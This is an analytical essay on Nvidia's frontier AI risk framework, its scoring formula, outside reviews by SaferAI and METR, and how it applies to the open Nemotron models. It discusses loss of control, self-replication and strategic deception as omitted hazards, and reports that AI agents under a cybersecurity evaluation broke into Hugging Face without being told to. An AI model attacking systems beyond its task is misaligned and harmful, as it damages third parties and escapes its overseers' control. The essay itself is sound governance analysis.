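Bias in a widely used hiring tool can do great damage, and an assessor might reasonably rank it above a remote catastrophe. But the scores would be 16 and 20 whether the catastrophe killed ten people or ten million, and whether the biased tool rejected a dozen applicants or a whole country's.

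More trivial hazards can also match the catastrophe's score. Suppose a packing robot often crushes parcels. The damage is permanent and instantaneous, but easy to detect and confined to one place, so the score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 16. If the catastrophe were also localised and easy to detect, like a chemical attack on one building, its score would be 1 × (2 + 2) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4, which is below the residual score for disinformation in Nvidia's example.

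Any hazard that staff consider very unlikely can score at most 16, a quarter of the maximum. For the hazards that frontier safety frameworks are supposed to address, the number of deaths alone could range from one to millions. The cap would be reasonable if the worst outcomes differed in severity by a factor of only about four.

Other parts of the procedure may partly compensate. The use case specification describes who could be affected, and the ethics committee can consider the size of a disaster however low its score is. "Localised", under predictability, might also roughly indicate how far a harm spreads. But it changes the score very little, and a random fault that affects three people would still get a worse rating than a uniform one that affects everybody. Nvidia could fix most of this by adding a factor for the scale of harm, with a much wider range than 0.5 to 2.

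### Multiplying ratings

Nvidia's formula resembles an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and rate each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the ratings to get a "risk priority number" and usually deal with the highest numbers first. Unlike Nvidia's formula, the older method bases severity on the failure's effect, from an annoyance up to a loss of safety.

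*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises this method because its ratings are ordinal. They put things in order without measuring the distances between them, so multiplying them is not defined. Wolters Kluwer, an information services company, uses pain as an example. "Excruciating" is worse than "some", but nobody can say it is twice as bad. The company finds the same mistake in safety guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, where the numbers imply that a remote but hazardous event is twice as risky as an improbable major one.

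Nvidia's table gives a high-probability hazard four times the frequency rating of a very improbable one, but the first could easily be thousands of times more likely. The UK's National Risk Register has used likelihood categories in which each range of probabilities is five times higher than the one below. With that spacing, the three steps from "high" to "very low" would represent a 125-fold reduction. Nvidia's formula would greatly understate the benefit of a filter that achieved this reduction. It would also overstate how likely rare hazards are relative to common ones, which happens to partly offset its failure to count the victims of a catastrophe.

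Small changes to the numbers can also reverse a ranking. If Nvidia had given the worst rating for duration, onset, detectability and predictability a value of 2.5 instead of 2, the ratings would stay in the same order and the maximum score would be 100. The catastrophe would then score 1 × 5 × 5 = 25 and the bias 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, so the catastrophe would rank above the bias. Nvidia does not explain why it chose 2.

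Some comparisons do not depend on these choices. If one hazard is at least as bad as another on all five attributes, and worse on at least one, it scores higher whatever numbers Nvidia assigns to the ratings. The disinformation example passes this test because the controls improve three attributes and worsen none, so it is safe to say that they reduce the risk, but not that they reduce it by 90%. The catastrophe and the bias fail the test because the bias is more frequent, while the catastrophe is more sudden, better hidden and less predictable. Only about 24% of the possible pairs of different combinations in Nvidia's table pass. For the rest, a different choice of numbers could reverse the order.

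Treating frequency and detectability as separate factors is also a problem, because the harder a hazard is to detect, the less staff know about how often it occurs. A team that has never noticed a backdoor might rate its frequency as very low on little evidence, which would cut the score to a quarter of what a high rating would give.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the tables that many organisations use to turn frequency and severity ratings into priorities. He notes that little rigorous research has tested whether these tables improve decisions. They can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, and they can do worse than chance when the most severe events are also the rarest. Nvidia's 36 scores are finer than the few coloured bands of a typical table, which helps with the problem of identical ratings but not with the problem of rare, severe events.

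There is still a reasonable case for using the scores to compare risks. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact quantity of a single risk provides little insight, and that relative levels across models and types of risk are far more valuable. A common scale also lets specialists in privacy, safety and bias discuss each other's hazards, and it can make disagreements more specific. Two engineers who both call disinformation a serious risk might discover from their ratings that they need quite different controls, because one expects frequent, obvious lies and the other is worried about rare ones that nobody will spot.

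The five ratings are much more useful than their product. Cox recommends using risk matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgments behind them, rather than abandoning them. Nvidia's template has columns for the initial and residual scores, but no space for the ratings that produced them. Including those ratings, with a sentence of evidence for each, would add a few lines to the model card and let customers see whether a low score came from a well-tested control or an optimistic guess. It would probably also have exposed the problem with the score of 49.

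### Four frontier hazards and two omissions

Simkin and colleagues give examples for each of their four frontier hazards:

- cyber offence, such as using AI to discover or exploit weaknesses in computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where AI helps someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction;
- persuasion and manipulation, including influence operations, disinformation and the erosion of democratic values;
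- discrimination at scale, through bias or unlawful treatment.

Nvidia identified these hazards through its own risk analysis and checked them against existing research. The list includes weapons and cyberattacks, which could cause sudden disasters, as well as discrimination and the erosion of democratic values, which usually build up over time. The formula gives gradual harms the lowest rating for onset, although they can progress far before anyone reacts.

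The list does not include loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that its operators did not intend and cannot stop, or automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI, perhaps faster than people can test or secure the results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, an analysis of risks from recent frontier models, covers cyber offence and persuasion, but its other three areas are strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI, which Simkin and colleagues cite, also has a section on loss of control.

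Nvidia partly addresses loss of control. The PRA gives autonomous agents a high risk level, and some of the suggested controls limit their autonomy. A team may also add its own hazards to the list the DRA works from. But if loss of control is not on that list, nobody has to estimate how likely it is or show that a control reduces it.

The wording of the cyber hazard is also too narrow. It refers to risks from "using AI", which suggests a human attacker with an AI tool. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no one had told them to attack it. Nvidia's repository could list the break-in as a cyber incident, but the source of the hazard would be the agent itself. The source in Nvidia's template is an adversarial prompt, and a filter for toxic prompts does little against an agent whose instructions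 are harmless.

Nvidia now sells its technology partly as an answer to this danger. In September 2026 it announced its Open Agent Safety Platform, which is meant to rein in rogue agents (Kobie, 2026, *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*). Nvidia evidently considers such agents a real hazard, so it is hard to see why its own risk assessment should leave them out. The current formula could score them without changes. A permanent, sudden, latent and random loss of control would score 16 if staff rated it very unlikely and 48 if they rated its probability as medium, and they would have to explain their choice.

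## How reviewers judged the thresholds and the risk analysis

Nvidia uses scores to rank hazards but has not said what score would stop a release. Two outside reviews of its framework used very different methods, and neither found a level of dangerous capability at which Nvidia must apply stronger safeguards. Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI, graded the twelve frontier safety frameworks that companies had published and gave Nvidia's 16%. METR checked the same twelve for nine common elements and found five of them in Nvidia's.

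### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Each group counted for a quarter of the overall score, and within each group the reviewers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. On each criterion a company could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, and firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One researcher made the initial assessment for the first three groups and another did so for governance, then two more checked the results for consistency. The reviewers published their reasons for all 780 scores, with supporting quotations.

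The reviewers rated companies only on their frameworks. They excluded model cards and research papers, although SaferAI's 2024 ratings had considered all of a company's public documents. They argued that a framework is a continuing commitment, while a model card may only record what a company did once. That is a reasonable rule, but it affects Nvidia more than some companies because Nvidia stores the results of its risk assessments in model cards, and careful testing that appears only there would receive no credit.

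The last column of this table shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies.

| Group | Nvidia | Median | Highest company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 14% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 11% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treatment | 14% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
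| Governance | 23% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 16% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8%, and Nvidia shared eighth place with xAI. The criteria describe what Stelling and colleagues call an aspirational benchmark, so the scores should not be read like exam marks. Nvidia's distance from the median is also too small to mean much, because neighbouring scores on a single criterion are often 25 points apart. The differences between groups of criteria are more informative. Nvidia did slightly better than the median on governance but came tenth of twelve on analysis and evaluation, the group that includes thresholds.

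Nvidia's staff had some idea of what SaferAI would look for. Simkin and colleagues twice cite an earlier SaferAI paper on rating AI developers, once beside their five-level scale and once beside their plan to stress-test frontier models.

### Identifying risks

The reviewers expected a framework to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and risks from AI systems that escape control or automate AI research. Nvidia covers the first three and cites plenty of literature and several incident databases, but it scored 25% for coverage because it leaves out the last category. The scoring seems too coarse, since Meta also scored 25% with a framework that covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In METR's list of the threats that each policy covers, only Nvidia and Google DeepMind include manipulation, which is a point in Nvidia's favour.

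Nvidia scored 7% on searching for risks that nobody has yet listed. Amazon scored highest, at 10%, and nine of the twelve companies scored zero. Nvidia earned some credit because Simkin and colleagues recognise that expert testers may notice emerging risks that standard tests miss. It did not score higher because those testers mainly try to provoke harmful, biased or disallowed outputs, which are problems Nvidia already knows about.

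The third part of this group is risk modelling, which means setting out the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm. xAI's framework, for example, breaks the development of a biological or chemical weapon into stages and identifies the critical ones. Nvidia scored 14%. Its disinformation example names a source (an adversarial prompt) and a hazard (disinformation), but leaves out who writes the prompt, how the output reaches readers, and how many of them must believe it before serious harm follows. Stelling and colleagues point out that without those steps, it is unclear how staff arrive at their ratings for frequency, duration and other factors.

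Nvidia's best mark for identification was 50%, for giving priority to severe and probable risks. Only Cohere scored higher. The reviewers call Nvidia's formula sophisticated and praise it for dividing severity into parts and adding observability. Their assessment is probably too generous, because Nvidia's severity rating ignores the number of victims, so the formula cannot reliably put the most severe risks first. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a process exists, not whether it is well designed.

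Their summary of Nvidia is also inconsistent. It lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" among the company's strengths and a lack of risk modelling among its weaknesses. The detailed scores support the criticism, since Nvidia got 0% on whether its method is precisely defined.

### A scale with no limit

Risk tolerance is the maximum risk a developer says it will accept. Nvidia scored 3% for it. Stelling and colleagues based 80% of this score on the average of three criteria: whether a company describes its tolerance in words, whether it attaches probabilities to scenarios, and whether it expresses the tolerance entirely in numbers. Nvidia scored 10%, 0% and 0%, an average of 3.3%. The other 20% depends on how the company chose its tolerance, for example by consulting the public or regulators, and Nvidia scored zero on this part. The weighted total is 2.7%, which rounds to 3%.

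The 10% was for a sentence in which Simkin and colleagues say that the MR score is "correlated to the maximum permissible harm". This implies that Nvidia has a maximum, and that it varies with the risk level. But they do not say whether a higher level permits more harm or less, and they do not give the maximum for any level, though their footnote to the sentence cites a paper called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

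Other companies also scored badly for tolerance. Google DeepMind got 4%, and the highest score was Meta's 22%. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Neither states what probability of such an event it would accept, so they scored only 13% and 16%. But both companies at least tell the public what kind of event they mean to prevent, and Nvidia offers nothing comparable.

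The same problem affects Nvidia's worked example, in which three controls reduce the risk score for disinformation from 49 to 5. Stelling and colleagues object that Nvidia does not justify either number or explain why a residual score of 5 is acceptable. They still gave Nvidia 25% for showing that its safeguards keep risk within limits, because it has a method for estimating risk before and after controls. Anthropic scored only 10% on this criterion, partly, it seems, because its framework at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed an equally dangerous model without them. Nvidia's framework has no such clause, but it also sets no fixed standard for safeguards.

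The reviewers say Nvidia could very easily add a risk tolerance, because it already calculates residual risk scores and would only need to set a limit for them. They add that Nvidia would have to justify that limit well, because the scale is abstract. They would prefer a limit in real units, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

That preference is right, because a limit on the current scores could do harm. If Nvidia required residual scores to be no higher than 16, every hazard that staff rated very unlikely would pass, however many people it could kill. A limit of 5 would still allow a very unlikely chemical attack on one building, which scores 4, but would block a shop camera that briefly miscounts the stock whenever the lights flicker. If staff rated that fault as medium probability, transient, rapid, easy to detect and uniform, it would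 score 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75. Nvidia would need to include the scale of harm in the formula before it could sensibly use a limit on the score as a tolerance.

### What a threshold should trigger

Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, so SaferAI's method uses two kinds of indicator instead. A risk indicator is a measurable sign that a model has become dangerous, such as its result on a test. If a model shows that sign, its safeguards must meet a set standard, called a control indicator.

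Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026, had a rule of this kind. The first half, which METR reproduces, applied if a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second half required safeguards that made it highly unlikely that realistic attackers could consistently obtain information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. "Significantly" and "highly unlikely" are vague, and Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic only 50% for each half. But an outsider could at least ask whether the model had the ability and whether the safeguards held.

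Nvidia's MR levels lead to something else:

- At MR1 and MR2, engineers document their evaluation results.
- At MR3, they also document their mitigations and review them periodically.
- At MR4, staff complete a detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader approves it.
- At MR5, an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, must approve the assessment.

These rules govern documentation and approval. A committee might insist on excellent safeguards, but the published levels do not require it to, so two committees could follow the procedure and still demand quite different protections for identical models. The level also does not depend on any particular danger. A general language model at MR5 faces the same requirement whether it has almost no information about pathogens or could guide a novice through making one.

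The variety of Nvidia's products is a fair reason not to write one rule for stock counters, surgical detectors and robots, but a much weaker reason not to write one for the few general-purpose models at the top of the scale. Other companies have written such rules for models of that kind. A threshold is most useful when a company writes it before it has a dangerous model, because its purpose is to show when the situation has changed. Nvidia therefore had reason to write thresholds in 2025 even if it had no frontier models then.

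Nvidia scored 15% for risk indicators. Simkin and colleagues name ten public benchmarks, including BBQ, which tests for biased language, and WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge. They call early warning signs crucial but set no benchmark score that would trigger action, so a model's WMDP score could double between versions without the published rules requiring a response.

The 15% is higher than the published weights would produce. Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia 10% for describing indicators in words, 0% for numerical thresholds, and 10% for monitoring changes outside the model, because staff repeat an assessment if operating conditions change. Weighted at 45%, 45% and 10%, these scores give 5.5%. The totals for Naver and Cohere are also higher than their component scores imply, so the reviewers may have combined the scores by a rule they do not explain. Using 5.5% would lower Nvidia's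 score for analysis and evaluation only from 11% to about 10%, and its overall score by less than half a percentage point.

Nvidia scored 6% for control indicators. One sentence in its framework has an if-then form: if a model shows the capabilities of frontier models before deployment, Nvidia will initially restrict access to its weights to essential staff and ensure that "rigorous security protocols" are in place. Neither the condition nor the commitment is testable, because Nvidia uses "frontier" in conflicting ways and, as the reviewers point out, does not define "rigorous".

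The reviewers suggest a more measurable standard, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) succeed. No company has published a standard like this, and none scored above 10% for numerical standards on misuse safeguards. Nvidia could probably produce one with less effort than most, because its staff already record which attribute of a hazard each control improves. They would also need to record the size of the improvement and the evidence for it.

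### METR's checklist

METR's December 2025 comparison is simpler, since it records only whether a policy contains each element. METR looked for four elements that it did not find in Nvidia's document:

- capability thresholds;
- conditions for halting deployment;
- elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do during testing;
- a timetable for evaluations.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements, and Amazon narrowly missed. Nvidia and Naver each had five, and only Cohere had fewer.

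METR counts eight of the twelve policies as having conditions for halting development, and Nvidia's is the only one of the eight without capability thresholds. Without thresholds, it is hard to see what Nvidia's condition could be. Simkin and colleagues mention "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but don't say when a pause would be necessary. Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia 25% for its policy on pausing because it needs to say precisely what would trigger a pause, which describes the passage better than METR's yes.

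METR also compares the policies with newer regulatory texts, which expose the same weakness. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of systemic risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Nvidia's MR levels would probably not satisfy this on their own. "Undefined capabilities in wide variety" is not measurable, and if an ordinary general-purpose language model is already MR5, it has no higher tier left to reach. California's SB 53 likewise requires the developers it covers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

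### Other reviews and the reliability of the scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), one of the better-known comparisons of AI companies, does not cover Nvidia, so it offers no second opinion on the company. Its winter edition, in which a panel of experts graded companies on their safety practices, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*, a news summary, names the other five companies as xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, which shows that vague thresholds are a problem even for the company with the highest SaferAI score.

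SaferAI's grading of Nvidia's framework appears to be the only detailed one, so its limitations matter. Rankings can change a lot depending on what evidence graders accept. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers a wider range of safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Nvidia's ranking might also change if graders included its model cards and published safety tools. It could rise, or it could fall if the evidence showed that Nvidia had not done what its framework promises.

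Individual scores also depend on judgment. The reviewers found that neither Amazon nor Nvidia justified leaving out loss of control, but they gave Amazon 0% and Nvidia 10% on that criterion, apparently because Nvidia made general remarks about speculative risks. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Removing G42 would leave the median at 18%, so this conflict of interest does not affect how Nvidia compares with the median.

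It is also unclear which text the reviewers graded. To explain Nvidia's score for protecting model weights, Stelling and colleagues quote a promise of "extreme isolation of weight storage" and "advanced insider threat programs". Neither phrase is in the framework dated August 2025. They may come from an earlier version, since METR had already listed a Nvidia framework in March. If so, Nvidia removed some of its most specific security commitments without announcing it, and part of its score is for measures it no longer promises. Alternatively, the reviewers may have taken the phrases from another document by mistake.

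Nvidia could easily clear this up, but no public reply is known. In describing their process, the reviewers do not mention asking companies to check their scores before publication. It would help most if Nvidia disclosed whether the ethics committee already uses an unpublished limit on residual risk. If it does, Nvidia could raise its 3% score for risk tolerance by publishing the limit and the reasons for it.

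## What the framework requires of the open Nemotron releases

SaferAI and METR assessed the text of Nvidia's framework. Applying it to a real product shows more clearly what it requires, and Nemotron is a good test because the models are general-purpose, built to run as agents, and free to download. Under a strict reading, an independent committee must approve each major release, while under a lenient one, Nvidia's engineers only need to record their test results. Nvidia does not appear to have said which reading it uses.

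### The models and what Nvidia publishes with them

Nvidia released its first very large open model, Nemotron-4 340B, in June 2024. Nvidia trained the 340-billion-parameter model on about 9 trillion tokens. It was meant mainly for other developers to use in generating synthetic training data. Several of the larger later releases began as Meta's open Llama models, which Nvidia shrank and retrained. By spring 2025, Nvidia had published Llama-based Nemotrons with 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters.

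Nvidia went back to training large models from scratch with Nemotron 3. The white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (December 2025) announced three sizes, called Nano, Super and Ultra. Nvidia promised in it to release the weights, training software, recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights".

These models use a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, and the number of parameters active for each token largely determines how much computation it takes to run. The figures below for the current generation come from three Nvidia technical reports, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026).

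| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion | 340 billion | About 9 trillion tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion tokens |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | Nemotron 3 Super plus about 1.2 trillion tokens |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | October 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion | Nemotron 3 Nano plus at least 1 trillion tokens |
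| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | October 2026 | 74 billion | 9 billion | Compressed from a larger model |

Nvidia made 3.5 Super mostly by distillation. It trained the older Nemotron 3 Super on a trillion tokens to match the probabilities that Ultra assigned to each possible next token. It later trained the model on another 65 billion tokens of software-engineering material, including whole code repositories, bug reports and records of agents at work. 3.5 Super scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, beating Ultra, which was four months older and had more than four times as many active parameters.

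Bolt is for people without a data centre. Nvidia stored most of Bolt's parameters in 2 bits each, and 74 billion parameters at 2 bits take up about 18.5 gigabytes. The 24 gigabytes in the model's name refers to the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card.

Nvidia publishes much more than most developers of open models. For Ultra, it released the finished model, a compressed version, the base model from before the final training stages, and a model that grades answers during training. It also released training recipes, practice environments for agents and several datasets, including one with 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub. For 3.5 Super, it produced about 2.8 trillion tokens of synthetic text in 22 Indian languages, far more than it used, and promised to release that too. Outsiders still cannot rebuild the models exactly, because Nvidia can release only the data it has the right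 to share.

Ultra performed about as well as the best open models when it came out. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports accuracy similar to that of GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen-3.5, all from Chinese developers, and output 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast. Some of that speed advantage may come from software, since Nvidia ran Ultra on its own program and the other models on a different one.

The best closed models are further ahead. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported scores of 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.1, released a month earlier, scored 88.1% and 50.8%. Nemotron 3.5 Super scores between the two on both tests, at 89.5% and 51.8%, which puts it ten or eleven months behind OpenAI. This gap is a rough estimate because the companies used different settings.

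### Four possible ratings for Nemotron 3.5 Super

Nemotron 3.5 Super is the newest large model in the family, and an assessor could justify at least two different scores for it on every row of Nvidia's preliminary risk assessment (PRA) table. The model's highest score on any row determines its model risk (MR) level.

**Intended use.** Nvidia offers the model to developers in general, which fits "no intended industry", a score of 1. But Nvidia also trained it on tasks for finance agents, such as finding evidence in company filings with the US securities regulator, and financial services score 2. Defence scores 4, and Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), published during an Nvidia conference in Washington, describes training Nemotron further to speed up intelligence work for a customer in the US Department of War. Nvidia could fairly reply that the customised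 model is Scale AI's product. The framework does not settle whether a use that Nvidia helps to promote counts as intended.

**Capabilities.** The model writes text and reasons about images, and "text generation" and "visual reasoning" both score 2. Hugging Face, where Nvidia publishes its weights, lists the smaller 3.5 Lightning under "Text Generation". That label is only for searching, but it shows that the low-scoring description is a natural one.

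A score of 3 is also possible, because molecule discovery has that score in the table. In November 2026 Nvidia packaged 3.5 Super with an open chemistry dataset and instructions for training scientific agents, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026). An assessor would choose 4, for a wide variety of distinct capabilities, if they thought the model's abilities were many but all known, and 5 if they thought nobody had the full list.

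On the framework's autonomy scale, the closest match for a file of weights is an inference API, which scores 1, because the weights do nothing until someone runs them. Yet *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a model designed for "long-running agentic workloads", and Nvidia tests it that way. In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, and nobody approves each step. About 4.5% of the model's attempts never finished, and these ran to roughly 700,000 tokens each. An assessor who rated the model on how Nvidia tests it would choose at least 3, for a non-deterministic agent, and could justify 5.

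The table shows how the choice of words affects who must approve the release.

| Level | Description that leads to it | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| MR2 | A model for text and images with no intended industry | Engineers document evaluation results |
| MR3 | A non-deterministic agent, or a tool for molecule discovery | Engineers also document mitigations, with periodic reviews |
| MR4 | A model with a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Detailed risk assessment, approved by a business unit leader |
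| MR5 | A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities, or an agent that acts without approval | Detailed risk assessment, approved by an independent committee |

All four descriptions are accurate. MR2 is the hardest to defend, because it requires ignoring almost everything that Nvidia says in the model's favour. MR5 is the best reading, because Nvidia publishes the weights so that others can train the model for their own purposes, and it cannot list in advance what they will train it to do.

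A model that Nvidia rates MR5 for its capabilities and then publishes should also stay at MR5. Simkin and colleagues accept use restrictions as a reason to lower a model to MR4, but Nvidia cannot enforce those restrictions on a copy on someone else's computer.

Adding a training-compute threshold to the table could miss more capable models. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, Ultra's main training run took 6 × 5.5 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹³ = 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and Nemotron-4 340B took 6 × 3.4 × 10¹¹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵. A rule that rated every general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations MR5 would therefore cover Nemotron-4 340B, from 2024, but not Ultra, the much better model from 2026. This supports Nvidia's doubts about compute, and a compute trigger would need either a lower threshold or an additional capability test.

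### What Nvidia has disclosed about its own ratings

Nvidia does not appear to have published an MR level for any Nemotron model. It has presumably assigned some, since assigning one is the first step in its procedure.

Nvidia disclaimed frontier models in 2025, which may indirectly indicate how it rated its language models. If it meant "frontier" in the MR5 sense, it rated all its language models of the time MR4 or lower, and a business unit leader could approve them without the ethics committee. But it may have used the word comparatively, in which case the disclaimer implies nothing about their levels.

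*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) credits Barnaby Simkin and Nikki Pope, who wrote the framework, under "Legal and Compliance", and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* thanks Simkin among its contributors. Nvidia therefore probably did not forget its procedure when it published Nemotron, and it could probably disclose the levels with very little work.

### Why Nemotron is not a frontier model

Nvidia's main definition requires a frontier model to exceed the most advanced models in existence, so Nemotron does not qualify while any other developer has a better model.

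Suppose the best closed model becomes able to guide a novice through making a chemical weapon in January, and Nemotron gains the same ability in November. By then the closed model has improved again, so Nemotron does not exceed it and is not a frontier model, even though it can now do what made the closed model dangerous in January. If Nvidia stays ten months behind, the same will be true of every dangerous ability that anyone else's model gains first.

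This matters because the framework reserves several protections for frontier models, or for models that show frontier capabilities before release. Nvidia promises to stress-test these models, initially restrict staff access to their weights, and limit fine-tuning without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, its service for adapting models. Nvidia may do some of this for Nemotron anyway, but the framework does not require it under its main definition of a frontier model.

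Restoring the word "match", which the Seoul signatories included and Nvidia left out, would change little here. Nemotron 3 Ultra matched the best open models, but the Seoul definition compares a model with the most advanced models of any kind. The main difference is that the Seoul commitments also ask companies to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and that level does not rise when a competitor releases a better model. Nvidia has a relative definition but no fixed threshold.

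Nvidia uses the word "frontier" more loosely in its marketing. In December 2026 it described GR00T 2, a model for robots, as "an open frontier world action model".

### How much risk a trailing model adds

A serious argument in Nvidia's favour is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much harm it adds to what people could already do. If a better model is already available, a weaker one may add very little. Defenders will also have had months to prepare with the better model, for example by finding and fixing the software flaws it can exploit.

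The fair comparison for this argument is with other open models. Comparing with the best closed model makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a closed model comes with filters and account bans that a downloaded one lacks.

On that comparison, Nvidia still has a decent case, because a criminal who wanted Ultra's agent skills in June 2026 could have got them elsewhere. Ultra was only about as accurate as three other models that anyone could download. Nvidia had also taught it many of those skills using examples generated by open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1.

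But a release changes more than accuracy. A faster model lets someone run more agents on the same hardware, and a model like Bolt lets them do it at home. The published recipes and practice environments make any open model easier to retrain. People can also improve a model's performance after release without changing its weights. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the score on Terminal-Bench rose from 62.7% to 71.9% when Nvidia ran several agents in parallel and had them check their own work.

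Further training can take an open model that is behind on average past a leading one on a narrow task. The biotech company Lila Sciences trained 3.5 Super to design recipes for quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. 24/7 Wall St., summarising an Nvidia press release, reports that the resulting model was 61% accurate, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and cost far less to run. Quantum dots are harmless, and one result chosen for a press release proves little about chemistry in general.

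The ten-month gap also matters because by late 2025 OpenAI was treating its best models as "High" for biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Anthropic had used its stricter weapons safeguards since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Nemotron 3.5 Super now has similar scores to OpenAI's late-2025 models on two general tests. Those tests don't measure whether it could help someone make a weapon, but the similar scores are a good reason to test for that.

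The marginal-risk argument can justify a particular release if Nvidia checks what other open models can already do and what its own adds, but it does not justify a definition that exempts every trailing model in advance. Developers of open models can also all use this argument by citing one another's releases, and the models anyone can download would still become more dangerous with each generation.

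### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

Nvidia could instead have used METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy with blanks to fill in, written for companies whose models are not yet among the best. It lets such companies skip the most thorough tests but requires them to prove that they are still behind, using scores that stay fixed when competitors improve.

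A company following the template can treat its model as safe to release, at least as far as catastrophes are concerned, only if three conditions hold:

- The model scores below fixed limits on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below further limits on cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

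The limits for the general tests are blank, but METR says to set them conservatively below the best scores of early 2024. Exceeding any one limit triggers the stricter half of the policy.

Nemotron would exceed these limits. METR's reference scores for GPT-4o, from May 2024, are 85.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 76.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, scores 89.1% and 82.0%. It scores below GPT-4o on HumanEval, a programming test, with 83.8% against 91.0%, but the model has to be under every limit. On LiveCodeBench, which METR suggests as an early sign of ability in AI research, the reference score is 48.8%. Nemotron 3.5 Super scores 88.2%, though on a later set of problems.

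The Nemotron releases come closer to failing the condition on chemical data. A Nemotron that Nvidia itself trained on its new chemistry dataset would fail, but if Nvidia only publishes the dataset alongside the model and a customer does the training, the release would not fail under the template as written.

A release that fails a condition can still go ahead, but Nvidia must make a serious attempt to find out what the model can do, trying as hard as a malicious person with the weights might, including by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks. An internal committee and an outside organisation then decide which dangerous abilities they can rule out. If they cannot rule one out, Nvidia must add the required safeguards or halt.

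The template also includes a defensible version of the argument that a trailing model is safe. A company may sometimes show that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general performance with that of another model that has already been tested. This works well if the stronger model was found to be harmless. The argument was no longer much use to Nvidia once Nemotron caught up with models whose own developers were no longer confident they were harmless.

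A drawback of METR's approach is that limits from early 2024 are now so low that many small models would exceed them, so a company would have to test models that almost certainly pose no serious danger. The company could raise the limits, but the template requires it to do so publicly, record the changes and get a committee's approval. This is still better than Nvidia's approach, in which the limit rises automatically and nobody has to justify it.

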